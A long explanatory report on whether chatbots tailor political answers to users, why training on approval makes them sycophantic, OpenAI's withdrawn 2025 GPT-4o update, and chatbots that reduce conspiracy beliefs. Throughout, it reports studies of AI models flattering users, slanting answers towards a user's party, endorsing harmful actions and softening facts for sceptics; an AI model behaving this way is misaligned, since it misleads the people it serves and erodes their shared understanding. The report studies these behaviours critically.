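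The right-leaning chatbot labelled 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines correctly, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one. Conservatives who chose the right-leaning one therefore got slightly less accurate answers, though this result depends on which outlets the researchers allowed each chatbot to search.

Both chatbots also had to consult an established fact-checking source, such as Snopes, whenever possible, which helped keep their verdicts similar. A commercial partisan chatbot might have no such rule, and its users could come to believe different facts. The researchers measured trust immediately after each conversation and had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from people giving the answer the task seemed to call for.

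There is some evidence that partisans already choose different chatbots. He and colleagues cite preliminary work from 2025 by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which found that Republicans on X tended to ask Grok for fact-checks more than Perplexity. He and colleagues describe Perplexity as more neutral. Grok belongs to the same company as X, and its makers have promoted it as "not woke". But the finding covers people who publicly ask a chatbot to settle a point on one platform, so it is weak evidence of whether Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots in private, where most of these conversations take place.

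Two people using the same chatbot may get different answers, since a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may adapt to each user. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested this possibility with 160 ChatGPT users.

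## Whether chatbots give different political answers to different people

In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, ChatGPT's political answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, found this by testing real people's accounts. Researchers who test invented users with strong opinions find much bigger differences, partly because these users reveal far more about their politics than most people do.

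### What a chatbot can know about its user

Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot's software passes a block of text to the language model, which can adapt its reply only to what that text contains. The text includes the whole conversation so far, so if a user mentions in her first message that she is a Democrat, this can still affect the tenth answer. Fortune (2025) reports that in a test of many models during the 2024 US election, statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" tended to sway the answers, to varying degrees.

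A user may also reveal her politics without mentioning them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that models could often infer people's politics from conversations about subjects such as music or cars, because tastes and vocabulary differ between political groups. These inferences will be wrong for some people, who may then get answers adapted to views they don't hold.

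Chatbot memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones, often without the user asking for it. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96 per cent of the entries without a request from the user. About 28 per cent contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive, which includes political opinions. Users can also write custom instructions, which apply to every new conversation.

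Finally, the text can include account details. CITP notes that even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the service.

### Four answers to each question

CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics in a survey, but the researchers did not share these answers with ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT a set of questions about the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. For example, it asked how tariffs had affected the country. It also told ChatGPT that the user cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race.

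The extension submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were given the four answers to each question together, in random order, and were not told which had used memory.

Each question has to be repeated because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. If a user got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated +1 with memory on, memory might have caused the difference, but two answers with memory off might have differed just as much. Asking twice in the same setting measures this random variation. In an invented example, two answers with memory off differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.6. Memory then accounts for the extra 0.1.

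The extra difference was also about 0.1 points, or 0.12 SD, and chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand. The calculation measures how far apart the answers were, not which were more partisan, although CITP describes the result as more partisan slant in personalised answers. In one of CITP's examples, a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for and named the price of medicines as the main concern. The answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved it towards the user's party and also made it more balanced. In the other example, a Democrat in Michigan was most concerned about democracy. With memory, the answer's score moved from 0 to −3 and it endorsed the Democrat in the race.

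On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points, towards the participant's own party. The evidence here is weaker, since chance could produce such a result up to one time in twenty. The same average could arise if nearly every answer moved slightly, or if one answer in 36 moved by three points, like the one in Michigan, and the rest stayed the same.

The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both were given with memory on, but so were about half of all the answers, so this would happen by chance about one time in four. The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasised, because the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT used. Memory affected the slant most in answers about news.

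CITP published these results on 9 November as a preliminary analysis and warned that the numbers might change as the team refined its methods and data. The design could also miss some personalisation. ChatGPT may have known participants' names and locations in both settings, so the comparison cannot detect any effect of those details. Participants could hide parts of an answer before sharing it, which may have removed some of the most personal passages. The researchers also wrote the questions, so the study could miss personalisation based on people's own wording, which often reveals what they think.

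### Invented users with strong opinions

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, used a DeepSeek language model to simulate users with five political outlooks, from far left to far right. In early 2026, these users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but they had instructions to defend their views and try to persuade the chatbot.

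According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users. CITP found no substantial difference in the sources ChatGPT used for its answers, but choosing evidence for an answer is a different task from suggesting what someone might like to read.

One measure of agreement depended on the invented user, which ended the conversation when it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot. It might have counted a polite concession, such as "you raise a fair concern", as persuasion. Other measures don't have this weakness. One was restaurant recommendations, which ChatGPT adapted to users' politics. The far-left user received 39 per cent of all ChatGPT's suggestions of health-food and vegan restaurants, whereas an even split would have given each of the five users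 20 per cent.

In the Brazilian study *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) told 21 models the user's politics directly. They wrote 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics with the help of AI and asked the models to rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. The models did this first with no information about the user, then with a description of a left-wing user, and then with one of a right-wing user. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −4 (furthest left) to +4 (furthest right).

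All 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's political views. Most leaned left when they knew nothing about the user and leaned right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and public security, and smaller on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The size of the shift varied greatly between models, and model size did not explain the differences.

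The models gave ratings and not written explanations, so the study can't support the claim in La Banca (2026), *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, that they left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's viewpoint. The study also didn't test whether the answers affected anyone, as Petter Törnberg, who co-wrote the study of a simulated social network, points out in Yıldırım (2026), *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor*. He adds that chatbots might sometimes reduce polarisation by helping people consider other views.

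### Why invented users may exaggerate the effect

Soares and colleagues put the user's politics in the system prompt, the text in which developers normally give a model its instructions. A model told that its user is right-wing and asked to rate a statement about taxes may treat the description as a hint about the answer the researcher wants, or may predict the user's own rating. Neither would show that the model would slant an ordinary explanation of tax policy.

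The invented users in *AI Pandering* gave subtler signals but argued persistently. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much agreement with users as direct questions did. Few real conversations involve sustained political argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that only 3.3 to 3.9 per cent of conversations in two large collections were political. In 89.5 per cent of the political messages, people were looking for information, writing or editing text, or processing documents. A typical user's history may contain recipes, spreadsheets and one question about postal voting, so a chatbot could infer little from it about how she votes.

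Bisbee and colleagues accept that their invented users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, and they describe their estimates as an upper limit. They also looked for a similar effect in 7,674 real political conversations with older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording from −1 (only terms typical of liberals, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only terms typical of conservatives, such as "illegal immigrant"). When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average.

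This suggests that chatbots also adapt to real people, but it is weak evidence that they change their position. People often repeat each other's terms to make a conversation easier to follow, and a chatbot can repeat a user's term "illegal immigrants" while contradicting what the user believes about them.

### Why tests outside the app may miss it

Most researchers test chatbots through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions directly to the model. This is cheap and quick, but it bypasses the app that ordinary people use, which may add its own instructions and safety filters. The API also does not supply a real user's ChatGPT memory, so a researcher who sends only a question cannot detect any effect of that memory.

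A chatbot can behave very differently in its app than through its API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways, using 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each in which a simulated user expressed conspiracy theories or delusions. For ChatGPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery or reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. For ChatGPT-5, it was somewhat more intense in the app. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the app is always better or always worse.

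The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. It did not test political slant, or memory, because the researchers used temporary chats. It does show that knowing a model's name is not enough to predict how the app will behave, and CITP cites it as a reason for testing people's own accounts. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which identical prompts got different responses through an API than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

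In another small study, reported by CJR, researchers at MIT and Penn State compared models with and without memory, using the interactions of 38 people. Memory made the models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to mirror their political views.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test through the same API after two months and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. Timoneda used the same script about abortion to compare Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. The overall average hardly changed if refusals counted as neutral, so an audit that reported only that average would have missed the difference between the versions.

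### Opinions, emphasis and facts

A chatbot can adapt an answer to the person asking without misleading them. If a soybean farmer and a steelworker both ask how tariffs have affected the country, the farmer may want to know about lost exports and the steelworker about protection from foreign competition. Answers that focus on these different effects can both be true, but they harm shared understanding if the farmer never learns that some industries gained, or the steelworker never learns that others lost. A judge would probably rate the two answers differently for political slant, but a single slant rating cannot show whether an answer added useful detail or left out the effects on other industries.

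Users may also ask for a political slant. According to CJR, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that its product should start near the political centre but become "super woke" or conservative if the user wants. A user who asks for a slant knows why her answers lean one way, but she may not know the reason if they change because ChatGPT has stored the fact that she works for a trade union.

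Timoneda tested opinions and facts separately in 7,500 conversations with six systems, through APIs or on local computers. Invented users revealed their views over several messages, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion should never be legal) to 10 (it should always be legal), GPT-5.5's average position ranged from 4.8 with strongly conservative users to 8.4 with strongly liberal ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Anthropic's Claude took one in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Systems can therefore treat users differently in how often they take a position, as well as in which position they take.

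Answers about facts varied less between users. On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus on climate change, answers from GPT-5.5, Claude and two other systems differed by less than 0.2 points between strong sceptics and people who strongly accepted the evidence. Gemma stayed close to the consensus but avoided taking a position in about half its answers to sceptics. Grok 4.3's average, however, fell from 9.6 when it had no information about the user to 6.8 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

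A chatbot can state the same fact more confidently to some users than to others. After their conversations with ChatGPT, Bisbee and colleagues asked it whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. It gave far-right users a clear "no" in about 60 to 70 per cent of answers, compared with over 85 per cent for centrists and liberals. When it hedged, it often acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers on the main cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good did not vary with the user's politics.

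Two users could therefore receive the same evidence about the election but come away with different ideas of how settled the question is. This result comes from invented users who had just been arguing about elections, so it may not apply to someone who asks the question without arguing first.

### What a tenth of a standard deviation could do

If ChatGPT shifts the answers it gives each person 0.10 SD towards that person's party, the net effect on an election may be close to zero, because the shifts for Democrats and Republicans go in opposite directions. The effect matters more for shared understanding, because the gap between what the two groups read would grow by 0.20 SD, or about 0.17 points on CITP's seven-point scale.

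The more questions someone asks, the more likely it is that the average of the answers they get will lean towards their party, though the expected size of the lean stays the same. If ratings follow a bell curve and vary independently from one answer to the next, a lean of 0.10 SD would make a single answer more favourable to the user's party than the memory-off average about 54 times in 100. The average of 100 answers would be more favourable about 84 times in 100, because the random variation largely cancels out while the lean remains. Most people probably ask far fewer than 100 political questions.

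It is unclear how much this slant changes anyone's opinions. A study by the Yale sociologist Daniel Karell and others, reported by PsyPost, found that relying on chatbots for historical facts can influence people's political beliefs. But a slant of 0.08 points might be too small to notice or to matter, and people also hear about politics from friends, television and their feeds. CITP tested answers over only four days, so its audit cannot show whether the slant grows as ChatGPT stores more about a person.

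Even at the low rate CITP found, a million requests for voting advice would produce about 3,500 outright recommendations. Because CITP found only two such cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 12,500.

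## Why chatbots agree with users, and what agreement does to them

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because companies train chatbots on people's judgements of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy may help explain why ChatGPT's political answers lean slightly towards the user's own party. It also affects non-political advice, such as whether to apologise to a sister. In experiments, flattering chatbots have made people surer that they were right, and people trusted these chatbots more than ones that disagreed.

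### How training on approval can reward agreement

Companies train a chatbot to be helpful partly by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use many of these choices to train a separate program, called a reward model, to give any answer a score, or reward. In the usual version, if two answers have the same reward, the model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher, the model predicts that people will choose that answer about 62 per cent of the time.

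The company then adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high rewards become more likely, while limiting how far it can depart from the original model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the result of an ideal version of this training:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

A smaller β lets the reward move the chatbot further from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same relation to train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, so a preference for agreement in those choices can affect that method too.

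Suppose a user writes that crime in her city has doubled, when it has fallen. The original model is equally likely to agree with her or correct her, and agreeing adds 0.5 to the reward. If β is 0.25, training makes agreement exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4, times as likely as correction, raising its probability from 50 per cent to about 88 per cent. The people who compared the answers preferred agreement only 62 per cent of the time, so training has amplified their preference. If β were 1, the chatbot would also agree 62 per cent of the time.

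The same training would produce less agreement with the false claim if the original model rarely agreed with it. A starting rate of 1 in 100 answers would rise to about 7 in 100.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree with more false claims. Under weak training, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, but under strong training a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

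For example, suppose every correction has a reward of 0. Most agreeing answers are clumsy, with a reward of −0.2, but one in twenty is charming, with a reward of 1. Agreement has a lower average reward than correction, but training with a β of 0.25 still raises it from 50 to 76 per cent of answers, because the formula gives heavy weight to the charming answers' high reward. With gentler training, at a β of 2, agreement's share would fall slightly.

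Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions. They either added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer or had the user ask whether the chatbot was sure of its first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

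The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement with the mistake where agreement earned the higher reward, and less where correction did. So training on approval does not always cause sycophancy, and in this test correction earned the higher reward on most questions. But these were mainly trivia questions, whose answers a rater can look up. On political questions, a rater often has more room to reward the answer she likes.

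People who rate answers may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, as happens with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

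OpenAI already trained the model on several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

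The company called this an early assessment. The ratings are a likely cause, but OpenAI's account includes no test that removed one signal at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested how personal information about users affected nine models. The information made the models more emotionally agreeable, while its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they played.

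Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the model did well on its standard tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

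### What companies gain and lose from flattery

A company that sells chatbot subscriptions needs people to renew them, and one that sells advertising earns more if people return often. OpenAI sells subscriptions and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. If flattery brings people back, it could increase income from both.

Direct evidence supports some parts of this argument. In its account, OpenAI confirms that it used users' ratings to train at least one model, and that it looks at ratings and patterns of use when it tests a new version on a small group. In experiments, people also say they would return to a flattering chatbot, but this does not show that they would renew a subscription, and OpenAI does not mention revenue as a reason for the 2025 decision. The claim that advertising will make chatbots more sycophantic is an inference, partly from what happened with feeds.

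Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. They measured users' preferences but did not study how companies make decisions.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They also had 1,510 Americans talk to two versions of a chatbot. One was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and the other was instructed to make users feel confident in the way they were already leaning. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

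Other researchers have found a preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to go on talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

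The two results are compatible. People may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that doesn't, but see no benefit in more agreement than they already get. The topics also differed. A person describing a quarrel with her partner may want sympathy, while someone deciding how to invest money, as in one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, has more to gain from being told about a mistake.

Flattery hurts companies too. OpenAI withdrew its update after only a few days and had to explain itself in public. Business customers have particular reason to object, since a firm that uses a chatbot to check contracts loses money if the chatbot approves errors. Shapira and colleagues point out that confident but incorrect answers force people to check more, which makes the software more expensive to use. This harm is easiest to see where someone can prove the answer wrong, whereas a user who hears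 that her view of immigration is perceptive may never find out what the chatbot left out.

### What companies have done, and how models score

After the 2025 episode, OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before release and would treat behavioural problems as a reason to delay a release, even if users liked the new version. Another remedy is to change the reward. In the example about crime, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of the agreeing answer would bring its probability back to 50 per cent. Shapira and colleagues proved that such a penalty can stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. The penalty requires software that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when an answer agrees only through what it emphasises.

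Scores vary widely with the test. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. The best of seven models affirmed the claim in 0.08 per cent of its responses, and the worst in 12.3 per cent. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

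Chatbots agree with users much more often when users ask for approval of something they have done. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former boss's signature.

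According to the paper, models affirmed users' actions 48 per cent more often than people did on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because The Decoder puts the gap at 38 to 55 points. People approved 39 per cent of the time, so the average model would have approved about 87 per cent of the time, a larger difference than the paper's wording suggests. However, the researchers left out answers that took no clear side, which were the majority, so the typical model's rate is based on only 885 of its 3,027 answers.

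Another measure, probably the most relevant to politics, is which arguments a chatbot chooses. The standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment agreed with its users fairly mildly, but 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the side they already leaned towards. A model can pass a test on five-sided squares and still select true arguments that favour the user's side.

### What a flattering chatbot does to opinions

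In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants first said how strongly they supported, for example, gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots.

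After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot made people's opinions less extreme and less certain. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and chose them more often. They also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which matches the earlier experiment in which people hardly noticed when a search chatbot favoured their views.

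Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made opinions more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. If these effects do have separate causes, a chatbot could be warm towards users and give them facts from both sides without losing much of its appeal.

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to flatter or disagree, and ordinary chatbots may affect users less. Conlon and Schwardmann report that, in the same paper, standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments are better evidence of what a very sycophantic chatbot could do than of what ChatGPT does in ordinary use. The paper was still a preprint in January 2026, when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

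An ordinary chatbot can have an effect on other tasks, though. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule, which is that the numbers rise. Someone who guesses that they rise by two will feel confirmed by 8, 10, 12, but she would learn more from 1, 5, 90, which fits the rule but not her guess. In the experiment, an unmodified chatbot made people more confident and less likely to find the rule, much as a deliberately sycophantic one did. A chatbot can mislead someone in this way without telling her anything false, because examples that fit a mistaken guess can also fit the real rule.

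### Quarrels, apologies and trust

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) studied personal conflicts instead of politics. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Participants gave their answers on seven-point scales.

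| Effect of the approving reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.55 to +2.07 points | +1.03 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.04 to −1.34 points | −0.49 points |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 to +0.96 points | +0.61 points |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about it. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones. People who received approving replies also trusted the chatbot more, by 6 to 9 per cent, and some praised it as objective or honest. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI changed the effect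 on their judgement.

All of these studies compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral chatbot, so they cannot show whether the flattery made people more stubborn or the criticism made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included one in a study of 1,099 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation made participants no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing the other side. Much of the effect on apologies may therefore have come from the disapproving replies.

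The same team's longer trial did find a drawback to sycophancy compared with a neutral chatbot. The trial had 1,364 participants, some of whom had no chatbot. The others discussed personal matters with one four times a week for three weeks. By the end, those with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD lower), although they spent no less time with other people.

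This could matter for politics if people came to find political conversations with friends too much effort compared with talking to a chatbot that seems to understand them at once. But the trial did not test whether people discussed politics less. It covered friendships, habits and careers, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues chose situations in which flattery was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep.

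### Whether users can allow for the flattery

A user who knows that a chatbot flatters her might discount what it tells her. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) examines this possibility with a mathematical model. In the model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects her, and its objective includes both being accurate and how well off she feels. According to the summary in The Living Library, this gives the AI an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe.

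Users who know that a chatbot tilts its answers towards their politics can fully correct for the tilt if it is always the same size. Suppose a tariff will raise prices by either 1 or 5 per cent, and the chatbot always gives people who favour tariffs a figure that is one point too low. Someone who knows this can add the point back. But if the chatbot sometimes tells them that prices will barely move when the true figure is 5 per cent, they can't tell whether the rise will be 1 or 5 per cent, however sceptical they are. In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who know about the political tilt remove the predictable part but still learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt are worse off, since they mistake the AI's accommodation of their politics for information.

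The experiments suggest that some users allow for a chatbot's flattery and others do not. The people who considered flattering chatbots unbiased were not allowing for it. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it favoured each person's own side. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but did not leave them further apart than people who had no chatbot. Those who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than those who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches people to allow for flattery.

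The participants made 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to save or how much tax someone owed, and very few were political. People have less reason to correct for bias when the flattering answer also suits their party. People who make mistakes about their savings lose money themselves, but one vote hardly ever decides an election, so voters lose almost nothing by believing what they like.

### Agreeing and provoking

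Chatbots and feeds both respond to what users do, but an engagement-based feed often holds attention by provoking people. A user can be furious with a politician and still stay on the feed to reply. If a chatbot infuriates her, she is angry with the product itself and may give the answer a thumbs-down or close the window, so a chatbot wins approval by agreeing with her.

A feed can harm shared understanding by making someone misjudge her opponents, while a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to leave her surer of her own case and less aware of theirs. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues concern opinions and certainty, not dislike of the other party. But if a user arrives angry from her feed and asks whether she is right to despise the people she has just read, a chatbot that agrees will encourage her contempt. OpenAI itself listed fuelling anger among the behaviours of its 2025 update.

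Some commentators still think chatbots are a better influence than social media. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites the Financial Times' data editor, who argued that AI, unlike social media, tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. A chatbot can do this and still flatter users. It can praise a user's reasoning and favour her side's arguments while telling her more about the evidence than an angry post would.

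The difference also affects which remedies are likely to work. Showing Twitter users in 2023 the posts they said they wanted to see would have given them a less angry feed. Asking chatbot users to rate answers may instead lead to more flattery, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering answers as better. OpenAI collected such ratings through the thumbs-up button, and they probably helped to produce the model it had to withdraw.

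## When chatbots bring people closer to the facts or to each other

A chatbot can also tell people things they would rather not hear, if someone instructs it to. Researchers have used chatbots to argue people out of conspiracy theories, to play a member of either party and to draft statements that a divided group can accept. Some commentators also expect everyday use of a few similar models to bring millions of people closer to expert opinion, even without anyone trying to persuade them.

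### Arguing with conspiracy theories

Many psychologists doubted that evidence could change a conspiracy theorist's mind, because conspiracy beliefs seem to meet needs such as feeling in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the evidence had been too general. Someone who thinks the US government brought down the twin towers may have read a great deal about the melting point of steel, which a leaflet about conspiracy theories doesn't address.

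In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their evidence and instructed to change their minds. The others talked to the same model about something unrelated. The conversations lasted about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

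Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The first fall was about 21 per cent, which implies that people started at around 80 and finished in the mid-60s, so the average participant still leaned towards believing the theory. But 27 per cent dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Ratings had not risen again two months later. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world. The conversations also reduced belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 election, by 10.6 points.

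Those figures come from the original paper, about which *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset and that the team had applied its rules for excluding participants inconsistently. With the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the headline reduction is still about 20 per cent. More reassuringly, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

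The method also works on theories that are only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans just after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the shooting was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to the chatbot reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot about the first were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new one. This is encouraging for shared understanding because supporters of both parties began with opposing theories and moved towards the same account of the event.

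Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. It reduced their confidence in the claims more than did a plain statement that the claims were wrong. The strongest believers' confidence fell most, though it also had the most room to fall.

### Why the arguments work

The chatbot might persuade people because it seems neutral, is polite or gives good evidence. *Just the facts* (2025), by the same three researchers as the original study, tested several versions of the chatbot. The effect disappeared only in the version told to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

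Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points in these shorter conversations, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The label made no detectable difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health despite being seen as AI.

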